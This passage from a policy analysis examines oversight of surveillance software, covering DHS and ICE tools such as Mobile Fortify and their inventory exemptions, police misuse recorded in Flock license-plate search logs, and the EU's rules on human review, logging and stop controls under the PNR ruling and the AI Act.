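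DHS made this argument before M-25-21. Under the Biden-era rules, according to Just Security, it decided that tools for translating and extracting information from emails and phones did not affect people's rights because a human reviewed the output.

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act might offer the people on ELITE's map more protection than the memo does. If the app counts as a "matching program" under the act, ICE must notify people and let them verify their information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish whether the act applies and found no sign that ICE had notified anyone.

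### Mobile Fortify: high-impact but unfinished

ICE officers use another app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people they have stopped. An officer photographs a face, fingerprints or an identity document, and CBP's systems search government records and return possible matches. DHS classifies the app as high-impact, so all the minimum practices apply.

ICE started using Mobile Fortify on May 20, 2025. In the January 2026 inventory, DHS still listed every required safeguard for the app as in progress, including the testing that should come before deployment, the fail-safe and the appeal process. DHS had not yet identified the app's potential impacts, and ICE had not tested the matching models itself because they belong to CBP. The memo did not yet require ICE to stop because the April deadline was still two months away. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*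 reports that, according to officials, officers used the app more than 100,000 times. The people they scanned had no finished appeal process if the match was wrong.

*DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) describes an immigration raid, documented by 404 Media, in which ICE's facial recognition app misidentified the same woman at least twice. People cannot refuse a scan, and DHS keeps the images for 15 years, even those of US citizens, according to Raw Story's *'Frightening': DHS says people can't refuse scanning by ICE's facial recognition app*.

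DHS and EPIC, a privacy group, disagree about how much officers rely on a match. The most recent known DHS policy forbids using facial recognition as the sole basis for enforcement, but EPIC (2025) objects that ICE treats the app's result as a definitive determination of immigration status. DHS says officers can accept, reject or question a result, according to La Nación's *El ICE y las nuevas formas de rastrear migrantes*. Officials also say the app has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status. That is plausible, since a quick check could clear someone officers would otherwise have held. ICE would need to monitor the results to show this, and in January it was still developing protocols for doing so.

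La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes* (June 2026) reports that DHS has also said Mobile Fortify's results are neither the sole nor the principal basis for enforcement. DHS used almost the same reasoning to exempt ELITE, yet it still classes Mobile Fortify as high-impact. A face match arguably affects what happens to a person more directly than an address does, but DHS's classification of the app shows that a tool can be high-impact even when officers review its output.

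Local police may soon have less to review. ICE plans to offer a version of what is probably the same app to more than 1,000 local agencies, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. After photographing someone, an officer would receive a text message with either an instruction not to detain the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. An officer who saw only that message could not compare the person with the photograph on file and would have to rely on whoever answered at ICE to confirm the match.

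### The Hurricane Score

The Hurricane Score was an ICE model that rated people from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to abscond. It covered immigrants whom ICE monitors in the community instead of detaining. ICE trained it on closed cases to find patterns associated with absconding. DHS's *Hurricane Score* entry lists sex and age among the model's variables. Officers could consider the score, along with many other factors, when deciding how closely to supervise someone and with what technology.

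DHS classed the score as high-impact, even though it is one factor among many and would seem to qualify for the same exemption as ELITE. The three tools compared as follows in January.

| | ELITE | Mobile Fortify (ICE) | Hurricane Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use since | June 2025 | May 2025 | February 2019 |
| DHS's classification | Presumed high-impact, but exempted | High-impact | High-impact |
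| Testing before deployment | Not required | In progress | Done |
| Impact assessment | Not required | In progress | Done |
| Operator training | Not required | In progress | Done |
| Fail-safe | Not required | In progress | "Not applicable" |
| Appeal | Not required | In progress | Ruled out |

The Hurricane Score had the most complete record, but people could not appeal their scores. DHS attributed this to "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" without specifying which. It acknowledged that an inaccurate score might lead to stricter supervision, and relied on officers to prevent this by weighing other factors.

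ICE had retired the model by July 2026. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organization, guessed in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* that the model had not helped the agency as intended.

### Exemptions and deletions in the inventory

In January 2026, DHS had 51 active AI uses that were high-impact and subject to the minimum practices, 46 that were presumed high-impact but exempted, and 108 that were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Many of the exempted tools belonged to ICE and CBP. In December 2024, under the Biden memo, DHS (2024) counted 158 active uses and identified 39 that affected safety or rights. The regulated share was about a quarter both times, so the change of memo does not seem to have shrunk it.

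Hendrix, who counted all 238 entries in the January inventory, found that more than 80% of the fields on risk management were empty. That figure overstates the problem, because DHS did not class the tools in 183 of the entries (77%) as high-impact, so they did not have to meet the minimum practices. Tools missing from the inventory are a more serious problem, since nobody outside the department can question the classification of software they have not heard of. In February 2025 the department's inspector general reported that DHS had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*.

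DHS posted a revised inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline, that filled in most of the missing information about safeguards for high-impact tools. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a policy group, asked what had been happening since April, when DHS should have stopped using any high-impact tool without the required practices. FedScoop reported no change to ELITE's exemption and did not report whether Mobile Fortify had gained a fail-safe or an appeal process.

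Some entries became less informative. CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers from high-impact to exempt without giving a reason, and deleted its list of safeguards from the entry. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a justification for each such determination, as far as the law allows. Tom Bowman, also of CDT, said that when DHS decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner." DHS did explain its downgrade of a visa database with facial recognition, which it described as an advanced search function. It also moved one airport screening tool up to high-impact, a change Bowman welcomed as more honest.

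ICE reclassified its License Plate Capture and Analysis tool as a pilot, although it had been using the tool since September 2025. It also deleted every entry about the tool's safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress." Agencies must apply the minimum practices even to pilots, where practicable. ICE gave no reason for the change.

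## Search logs in the Flock license-plate network

Flock's software logs every search an officer makes, along with the officer's name and stated reason. Police departments that use Flock's cameras therefore have much better records than ICE, which deleted what it had published about the safeguards on its plate-reading tool. Reporters and campaigners have obtained millions of these log entries, and some officers have lost their jobs or faced charges because of them. But the logs mostly record what officers typed, and this sometimes differs from what they were actually doing.

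### Searches and alerts

Flock has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and makes about 20 billion scans a month, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*. The system stores each passing vehicle's plate, make, model, color and other visible features, along with the time and place.

Police receive alerts from the system, as in Plymouth, and can also search its stored data. An agency's watchlists, called custom hotlists, can describe a vehicle by make, model or color as well as by plate. To search, an officer enters a plate or a description, picks a period and chooses which agencies' cameras to include. The search can cover the whole country. An officer who searches for a plate has already chosen the target, and the software only reports where that vehicle has been.

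Officers rarely limit a search to one town. The Woodburn Police Department's *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026) reviews search logs from the Oregon city's network, which never had more than 23 cameras. Between January and November 2025, 4,734 agencies ran 3,318,618 searches that included Woodburn's network. Only 306 of those searches covered Woodburn alone, and in September and October fewer than 1 search in 200 returned anything from the city's cameras. The total therefore greatly overstates how often police tracked a car in Woodburn. But the city's log recorded every search, so its small police department ended up with a record of searches by police across the country.

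### What the logs hold and who can read them

Flock keeps several logs, which the website Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* describes for people who want to request them.

| Log | What it records | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Organization audit | Searches by the agency's own staff: name, plate, reason, case number, time, period searched and number of cameras | The agency, and the public if it releases the log |
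| Network audit | Searches by any agency that included this agency's cameras | The same, but without officer names and plates since December 2025 |
| Event log | Changes to the system, such as new hotlist entries, users and sharing permissions | The agency, and the public if it releases the log |
| Public search audit | Whatever fields the agency chooses to publish | Anyone |

Flock can also read the logs. In August 2025 its founder, Garrett Langley, had to correct inaccurate public statements about the company's work with federal agencies. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) wrote that Flock had gone through the audit logs to find out what had happened, and acknowledged pilot programs with CBP and with Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE.

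An auditor who reads only the search logs can miss some tracking. An officer who adds a former partner's plate to a custom hotlist could receive an alert whenever that car passes a camera, without running a search. The hotlist entry would appear in the event log.

### What outsiders found

The first big disclosure came from Danville, Illinois, where police released their network audit after a public records request. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* identified more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. Officers had entered reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE WARRANT." ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, so it was getting the data through police departments that did.

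A police audit in Columbus, Ohio, found more than 15,000 immigration searches among almost 20 million, or less than 0.1%, according to WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026). However, an audit would probably miss any immigration search that an officer logged only as "investigation".

On May 9, 2025, an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched cameras in several states and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female," according to a letter to Flock from Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025), two members of Congress. EFF's *Flock Safety's Feature Updates Cannot Make Automated License Plate Readers Safe* (2025) puts the number of cameras at more than 83,000. Flock called the news coverage misleading and said police were looking for the woman as a missing person at her family's request. The log shows that the officer knew about the abortion and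 thought it worth mentioning, but not whether it was why he searched for her, since a worried family could have told him about it.

EFF (2025) also examined more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies and found hundreds connected with protests. More than 50 agencies ran these searches, often giving no reason except "protest." Some searches had a good explanation, such as the 22 that police in Wichita, Kansas, ran to investigate a tip that somebody planned to harm protesters.

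Other searches had little to do with serious crime. EFF later found that school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up more than half of all their searches in that period. Twenty-six agencies used the network for noise complaints.

The reason police log for a search can also make it look worse than it was. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged one search as "Employment Background," which made it seem that they were vetting a job applicant by tracking their car. The chief told EFF that the wording was poor and that a background check had turned up a possible violation of a protective order.

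### Vague reasons and false ones

Flock's search logs often contain too little information to check the reason for a search. The American Civil Liberties Union cites an Electronic Frontier Foundation finding that, of 11.4 million nationwide searches over six months, more than 14% (about 1.6 million) had only the word "investigation" in the reason field. International Business Times' *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'* reports that "TBD" appeared in more than 6,300 searches, and that one officer wrote "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone."

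Publishing the logs gives officers a reason to write less in them. A Houston-area police intelligence center told officers to be "as vague as permissible" because the entries could become public, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*. The ACLU points out that nobody would have heard of the Texas search if the officer had left out one word. After the controversy over that search, Flock audited its logs and reported finding no credible case of police searching for vulnerable women seeking healthcare, but such an audit would not find an officer who had lied about the reason for a search.

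Flock has tried to block forbidden searches by their wording. In July 2025 it began filtering searches of California data for terms related to immigration and reproductive healthcare, according to an email from Flock Safety (2026) to the city of Palo Alto. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had negotiated similar filters for his state, concluded that they were meaningless if an officer could write "crime" instead. In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to choose an offense from a menu, which prevents entries such as "LMAO" but doesn't stop an officer from choosing the wrong offense.

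Investigators in Haines City, Florida, allege that a Flock user searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026, or about once a day, and justified some of the searches with entries such as "Drugs/Narcotics." She was not under criminal investigation. FOX 13 News' *Flock adds new guardrails* reports that he told investigators he wanted to know where his children were while they were with their mother.

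Case numbers are better evidence than stated reasons because someone can check them. In Sunnyside, Washington, investigators found that one officer had searched for a single plate 189 times, often under case numbers unconnected to it. Hogencamp (2026), in *Sunnyside police officer accused of Flock misuse*, reports that the inquiry began when a journalist noticed the repeated plate in public records and emailed the department. The officer was able to search under false case numbers, but those numbers made the officer's explanation much easier to disprove. Checking them requires the case files, which the public usually can't see.

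### The fields removed in December 2025

Journalists and activists reported in December 2025 that Flock was removing information from the logs it shares between police departments. Flock confirmed this in a December 9 email to police customers, *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures* (Colwell, 2025). It told them that network audits would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description or the free-text reason. The audits would still show the searching agency, the date, the type of offense and an identifier for the search.

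The email gave January 31, 2026, as the planned date for these changes, but at least some took effect earlier. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) quotes a police reply to a records request that dates the removal of names, plates and vehicle descriptions to December 11. The log entries van Pelt published include searches from 2024 with those fields blank, so the change seems to apply to old records too. It is less clear what happened to the search reasons. Van Pelt's website still lists a reason column in the network audit, but that column may now contain only the offense type.

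Flock had good reason to hide license plates, because at least four police departments had released logs without doing so, and van Pelt had made more than 2.3 million of the plates searchable online. Some belonged to crime victims or to people in active investigations. But as 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* points out, Flock could have hidden the plates only in files for public release, instead of withholding the details from the police departments themselves.

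A department can still see the full record of its own officers' searches, but it can no longer notice when someone at another agency is using its cameras to follow the same car every day. It could quote a search's identifier and ask the other agency about it, but without the plate or the name it would have no reason to choose that search from several million. Six months before the change, Langley had promised that every search and its reason would stay permanently in the audit trail of each agency whose cameras the search covered.

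### Before and after Audit Assistance

Until 2026, Flock largely left its customers to review the search logs it kept. The company told Senator Wyden's office (2025) that it did not proactively audit how police searched the data. In April 2026 it released Audit Assistance, an optional tool that looks for unusual searches and sends them to an administrator at the police department. For example, it flags officers who repeatedly search for the same plate or search while off duty. According to Techlicious (2026), it also flags searches for one plate under several case numbers.

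The best date for the general release of Audit Assistance is April 14, 2026, the date on Flock Safety's announcement (Flock Safety, 2026). Georgia CEO published the announcement two days later as *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026). In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) wrote on August 13 that the company had introduced the tool 16 weeks earlier, which would be April 23, but Langley was probably approximating. Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, had tested the tool before its general release.

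The launch allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because the logs already existed and only the way people reviewed them changed. Before April, a log could contain evidence of misuse without anyone acting on it. In Katy, Texas, prosecutors allege that an officer used Flock to track his ex-wife from November 2024 to April 2025. Police opened an investigation only after she complained that October, according to Covering Katy News' *Flock tracks the police, too*. The officer has pleaded not guilty, and it is unclear whether anyone had questioned his searches during a routine audit.

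By August, more than a third of Flock's customers had turned the tool on, and cases of suspected misuse were emerging quickly. Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees after the software identified possible misuse. DeKalb County suspended eight after an audit, and Richmond County fired three deputies, who were then arrested. Flock Safety's *Flock’s Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia* (2026) reports that five officers there lost their jobs and faced arrest after an internal audit. CBS News' *Former Georgia police officer charged with misuse of license plate reader system* (2026) reports that more than three dozen law enforcement officials have been arrested or charged over plate readers since August.

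Some of these cases involved searches from 2024 and 2025. The evidence had been in the logs for a year or more, which strongly suggests that the lack of regular review allowed misuse to continue.

It is harder to say how much of the change the software caused. Departments chose whether to turn it on, so those that did may have been more willing to investigate their own officers. Public attention was also growing. According to HeadTopics' *Bloomingdale officer indicted for misusing Flock*, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, audited their searches days after a television station requested records, and identified an officer whom a grand jury later indicted. More arrests also do not show that misuse has fallen. The searches in Haines City allegedly continued for about two months after the launch, although it is unclear whether the department was using the tool.

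Prosecutors in Indianapolis charged five current or former officers in September 2026. Court records attribute more than 4,400 searches to one of them, the last in August. Biometric Update's *Flock’s nationwide surveillance network faces mounting scrutiny* notes that many such cases went undetected for months.

### The August rules

On August 13, 2026, Langley announced that several optional safeguards would become mandatory. He told The Verge that "we got this one wrong," as quoted in Engadget's *Flock tries to make its cameras harder for cops to misuse* (2026).

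| Safeguard | When it applies | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Assistance for all police customers | By the end of 2026 | None announced |
| Automatic lockout of flagged users until an administrator reviews them | No clear date | None announced |
| A case code for every police search | By the end of 2026 | Emergencies, which the system flags for review |
| Plate data kept for 7 days by default instead of 30 | New default from August 2026 | Existing customers keep their current period, and agencies can choose another |

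The dates for the Audit Assistance requirement also conflict. In a video, Langley said that Flock was requiring it "as of today," but his written announcement gives customers until the end of the year. Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) gives the deadline as January 1. The written version is more precise, so August 13 is best understood as the day Flock announced the requirement. Langley also spoke of lockouts as if they were already in place, but in September Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff were still asking when lockouts would become mandatory.

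The seven-day period applies to the cameras' data, not to the search logs, so it limits how far back an officer can trace somebody's movements. It would have done little to stop the alleged tracking in Haines City, because someone who searches every day needs only the past day's data.

A lockout could have stopped that officer much sooner if the software had flagged him and an administrator had taken the flag seriously. FOX 13 News points out that the new rules do not require departments to do their own audits, and Langley has asked state legislators to require them. The Institute for Justice (2026) argues that audits fail when too few people are assigned to them, and says it saw this in its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia.

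Administrators can also misuse the system. Angell (2026) reports in *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* that an IT employee with administrative access at the University of Georgia's police department ran 85 unauthorized searches, some of them about a hit-and-run involving his wife. A department would need a second person to review searches by whoever receives the flags.

On December 2, Flock announced nearly 400 layoffs and a new product to protect its plate readers from abuse. Police1's *Flock cuts 28% of its workforce, plans new safeguards against misuse* (2026) reports that the founders did not explain in their memo how the product would work.

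### How much misuse the tool catches

Flock regards the arrests as proof that its safeguards work. "Technology does not create misuse. People do," Flock Safety (2026) argued in July, and Langley later called the headlines about arrests a success. He has a point, since many older police databases are at least as easy to abuse, and a department that finds no misuse may not have looked for it.

In *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026), the ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool could be catching 95% of them or 5%. It wants an independent evaluation. The problem of missed cases arises here too, where the software selects police officers for attention.

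Suppose officers make 100,000 searches, of which 200 are improper. The tool flags 80 searches, 60 of them improper, so it misses the other 140. A department that looks only at the flags sees that three-quarters were justified and concludes that the tool works well. If an auditor then checks 1,000 of the unflagged searches at random, they will find one or two improper ones on average, and about a quarter of the time they will find none. An evaluator would therefore need to check several thousand searches against case files, or add staged examples of misuse to see whether the tool catches them.

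The audits that cities have published are too different to fill the gap. Atlanta reviewed 115,578 searches and flagged about 79, or 0.07%, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (2026). The sheriff's office in Hall County, also in Georgia, reviewed 758 and flagged 85, or 11%. It later linked some of those to legitimate work, including homicide investigations. Hall County's rate was about 160 times Atlanta's, probably because the two audits selected or judged searches differently. Atlanta has since moved to monthly audits.

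### Misuse is not the same as error

The officers in these cases allegedly used accurate data for an improper purpose, so better software would have helped them find their targets. An audit can expose this kind of misuse because the important facts are who searched, for which plate and how often, and the organization audit records all three.

A tool that looks for unusual behavior by officers can miss software errors, because an officer who acts on an alert from a misread plate may have done nothing improper. Langley puts the error rate at fewer than 9 "human-reported errors" per million alerts. The true rate is probably higher, because an officer who notices a wrong plate and drives on has little incentive to report it.

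Accurate data can also lead to a wrongful arrest. After a crash in Florida killed three people in October 2025, investigators arrested Lindsey Isaacs partly because a Flock camera had recorded her car several miles from the crash. She spent 13 days in jail before prosecutors declined to charge her, and they later charged another driver. Flock argues that its record was correct and that investigators should have considered whether it helped to clear her. A log of the search would show that investigators looked up her car, but not why they treated the sighting as evidence against her.

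### What a log needs when software chooses the target

Besides looking up plates, Flock's software can suggest vehicles that might belong to a suspect's accomplices, a feature called Convoy Search. Schneier (2026) notes in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* that police have also looked for people using text searches such as "person on skateboard." Flock says that searches for people work only on images from its other cameras, not its plate readers. In both cases, the officer supplies a starting point and the software selects the vehicles or people that fit.

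The search logs record the text an officer typed, but the fields listed on Have I Been Flocked? do not include a score, a threshold or a software version. Suppose an officer searches for a red pickup truck with a ladder rack. The software gives one truck a score of 0.81 and another 0.80, and the officer investigates the first. The listed fields would show who searched, when and for what, but not that a second truck matched almost as well, which a lawyer for the first driver would want to know.

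To make that possible, a log would have to include each result's score, the threshold it had to reach and the results that fell just short. It would also need the rule for what counts as a match, because a score alone would not have explained Feder's stop in Plymouth, where the software accepted a plate with two extra characters as a match. For a system that flags suspicious journeys, the log would need to include the pattern the driver had matched, which the Border Patrol did not disclose in its tips to local police.

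The software version matters because Flock retrains its plate-reading models every week. An auditor who ran the same photograph through the software a month later might get a different answer, and the photograph might already have been deleted under the new seven-day default. Flock's new "Evidence Mode" lets detectives preserve data for an investigation, but the driver may not learn about the search until long after the data they didn't preserve has been deleted. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but a log is of limited use for checking a mistaken match if nobody has kept the image or the version of the model that produced the match.

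## European law: individual review, two checkers and a stop button

Flock decides what its search logs contain, but in the European Union (EU) the law settles some of these matters. It already requires a person to review each airline passenger whom software selects. From December 2027 it will also require many other kinds of AI systems to have logs, trained overseers and a way to stop them.

The rule on passengers is based on a 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, had challenged the Belgian law implementing an EU directive on passenger data. The court left the directive in force but added so many conditions that one scholarly commentary is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

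### How software selects air passengers

Every flight booking creates a passenger name record (PNR), which includes the traveler's itinerary, contact details and form of payment. For flights between the EU and other countries, airlines must send these records to a national office called a passenger information unit. EU countries can also require this for flights within the EU.

The unit's software compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects. It can also apply pre-determined criteria, which are patterns that officials associate with terrorism or serious crime, such as (to invent an example) a one-way ticket bought in cash the day before departure. If the software finds a "hit," a member of the unit's staff reviews it and decides whether the police or another authority should examine it further.

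The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) cites European Commission figures on these reviews. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people identified by the software were incorrect matches. They therefore disagreed with the software most of the time, which automation bias would not lead one to expect.

The figure does not show how many mistakes the reviewers missed. Suppose the software flags 600 travelers and reviewers reject 500 of them. If 550 were wrongly flagged, including all 500 the reviewers rejected, then half of the 100 people whose names went to the police were wrongly flagged too. The court also acknowledged that the software could overlook dangerous passengers, but gave no figure for how often.

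The court found the system suitable for its purpose despite its frequent errors, because the software had already helped to identify some passengers who posed a risk. But it held that this suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. That is a lot to ask of reviewers, given how many errors people miss in experiments. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), from a network of digital rights groups, called it regrettable that the court had not struck down the directive.

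### What the court required of reviewers and criteria

Each unit must give its staff objective criteria for reviewing a hit, so that the outcome does not depend on who is on duty. Reviewers must check whether the person may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the software's selection is discriminatory. If they find no grounds for reasonable suspicion, they must not pass the result on. Authorities that receive a result must, where applicable, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. The unit must document both the human review and the automated processing.

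The selection criteria must be specific enough to target people who could reasonably be suspected and must take account of facts that point to innocence. Even neutrally worded criteria are unlawful if they put an ethnic or religious group at a particular disadvantage. Units must review the criteria regularly and use their experience to reduce false hits, which would require them to learn from the cases of people they cleared.

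Travelers have no automatic right to see the criteria while the authorities are handling their case. But they must be able to understand how the criteria and software work, so they can decide whether to go to court. If they do, the judges must be able to examine all the evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. Travelers must have the same opportunity, except where state security is at risk.

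None of this helps a traveler who never learns that software selected them. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* says the court seems to have introduced a duty to notify people after a positive match. The judgment doesn't state this duty outright, so countries could interpret it differently.

### Why the court ruled out self-learning software

The directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria. According to the court, this excludes self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review. If nobody can tell why a program selected someone, a reviewer can't properly check the hit and the traveler can't effectively challenge it.

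Suppose officials give a late booking two points and a cash payment three, and the software flags anyone with five. A reviewer can see why a traveler was flagged and ask whether there is an innocent reason for both facts. The ruling forbids software that changes the points every night based on whom the police arrested that day. Such software might flag a traveler on Tuesday whom it had ignored on Monday, although no official had chosen to change the rule.

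It is less clear whether a unit could train a model on past cases, have officials approve it and then leave it unchanged. The literal ban seems not to cover such a model, because it would not alter its own criteria. But if the model were too complex for anyone to explain its hits, the court's objection to opaque software would apply just as strongly.

### What has changed since the ruling

Countries have been slow to amend their laws. In March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, was still urging them to do so as soon as possible. The EDPB's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) also recommends applying the test of reasonable suspicion earlier, so that the facts that lead a unit to target certain travelers must meet it before the software runs. This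 would protect more people than checking only the hits, but it is hard to reconcile with software meant to find people nobody yet suspects.

Governments were more concerned about flights within the EU. The court had ruled that a country may cover all of them only when it faces a genuine terrorist threat, and for a limited time. Otherwise, it must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports and review that choice regularly. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* reports that the country chairing the Council saw "strong operational reasons" to keep covering these flights, and that governments discussed looking for alternatives that would comply with the ruling.

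Two EU regulations from 2025 cover a related set of data, the identity details that airlines collect from passengers in advance. One sets criteria for choosing flights within the EU, and the EDPB considers those criteria consistent with the judgment. As a general rule, the EDPB wants countries to reassess their choice of flights at least every six months.

Countries must also stop keeping every passenger's data for five years. After six months, they may keep a person's data only if there is objective evidence that the person poses a risk, according to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

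### Which surveillance the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its main rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems, and for surveillance they start on December 2, 2027. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including several in biometrics, policing and border control.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission, the EU's executive, reads the list. Under the draft, having a human reviewer does not change whether a use is on the list. A supplier can exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Requiring human involvement is not enough to exempt a system. The US Department of Homeland Security used nearly the opposite reasoning to exempt ELITE. A supplier also can't avoid the rules by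 dividing a product into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would treat parts that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system.

The following hypothetical systems show where the lines fall.

| Hypothetical system | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Police cameras compare passers-by with a list of suspected shoplifters as they walk past | Banned |
| Police software searches old footage for a robbery suspect's face | High-risk |
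| Police software predicts which residents will commit crimes, using only their age, job and address | Banned |
| Prison software estimates whether a convicted burglar will reoffend, based partly on past offenses | High-risk |
| Police software flags people as possible extremists from their online posts | High-risk |
| A map predicts where burglaries will happen next week | Not high-risk |
| A roadside camera looks for the plate of a stolen car | Not high-risk |
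| A camera system predicts dangerous crowding at a concert | Not high-risk |
| An intelligence agency uses face searches only to find foreign spies | Outside the Act |

The Commission leaves out crime maps because they assess places, not individuals. That would exclude software like PredPol, so people living in the areas it flags would gain nothing from the Act's rules on oversight and logs.

License plate readers are excluded because they look for vehicles, but the Commission warns that how their data is used later can matter. Software that judged drivers by their journeys, as the Border Patrol's does, would probably be profiling them. It would then be high-risk, or banned if it predicted crimes from the profile alone.

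Gun detectors are harder to classify. The draft guidelines do not treat a tool that spots armed people at a reported crime scene as high-risk on that basis alone, so a detector like the one at Kenwood High School would probably also fall outside the high-risk category. The guidelines are not final, however, and courts could interpret the list of high-risk uses differently. Whether or not the software is high-risk, a separate EU directive restricts police decisions based solely on automated processing.

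### Article 14: understanding, overriding and stopping

Article 14 is mainly a design rule for suppliers. They must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
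- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure

All of these apply "as appropriate and proportionate," which gives suppliers some room to argue about what a particular product needs.

The provision on automation bias is the weakest because it addresses whether reviewers know about the bias but not whether they overcome it. Instructions alone did not overcome the bias in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, so a supplier could add a warning to the screen and change very little. Measuring how often reviewers approve planted false matches would be a better test, but Article 14 does not explicitly require one.

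The power to override is more concrete, because an inspector can check whether the software includes it. A face search system might let an officer reject a match, but only after automatically sending the name to every patrol car. The officer could disregard the result, but might not be able to usefully reverse it once other officers had acted on it. Whether that satisfies Article 14 is open to argument.

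The stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state." For a surveillance system, that could mean face matching stops while the cameras keep recording. The Act leaves the supplier and the user to decide who can press the button. SNCF's operators in France did not have that power. A police force could similarly reserve it for a supervisor who is rarely in the room, unless a regulator decided that this made oversight ineffective.

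### Two checkers for a biometric match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance by features such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble allows the operator to be one of them, and they may work for different organizations.

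When matches came with a "same person" label, Howard and colleagues' volunteers accepted 25% of the false ones and 72% of the true ones. These rates suggest that if a second, similar checker decided independently and both had to agree, the two would accept about 6% of the false matches (0.25 × 0.25) and 52% of the true ones (0.72 × 0.72).

| In a crowd with 100 false and 90 true alerts | One checker | Two independent checkers |
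|---|---|---|
| False alerts accepted | 25 | about 6 |
| True alerts accepted | about 65 | about 47 |

Two checkers would prevent most of the remaining wrongful stops but let more wanted people go. In practice, both effects would be smaller, because a convincing lookalike tends to fool both people. The benefit would shrink further if the second checker knew the first had agreed. The Act's requirement that they check "separately" ought to prevent this, but the Act doesn't specify whether the second checker may see the first one's answer.

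The rule also has a large exception, since it does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police chief can't skip the second check without such a law, but the Act gives no test for what is disproportionate. A government could argue that a wanted person would walk away before a second officer had looked at the match. Police might then be exempt from the rule while private operators, such as stadiums, still had to follow it.

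### Article 12: what a biometric log must hold

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists four things that the system must be able to log as a minimum:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- who verified the result

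An investigator could use these four items to identify the officers who confirmed a false match and to see the image they saw. London's police delete the footage from a deployment within 31 days, so this is much harder when a complaint comes late.

The minimum does not expressly include the similarity score, the threshold or the checkers' conclusions. A log could therefore identify two officers without showing that one of them had doubts. The minimum also covers only the input data that produced a match, so it would not help find wanted people the system missed. Article 12 also more broadly requires recording events relevant to identifying risks, which a regulator could interpret to include scores and rejected matches.

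The reference to the database is also ambiguous. If a police force changes its watchlist every day, recording the list's name will not show who was on it on a given day. An investigator would need a dated copy, which would mean keeping personal data that the police might otherwise delete.

### Article 26: who oversees, and how long the logs last

Suppliers can build in all these controls, but someone must be available to use them, so Article 26 places duties on deployers, the Act's term for organizations that use a system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

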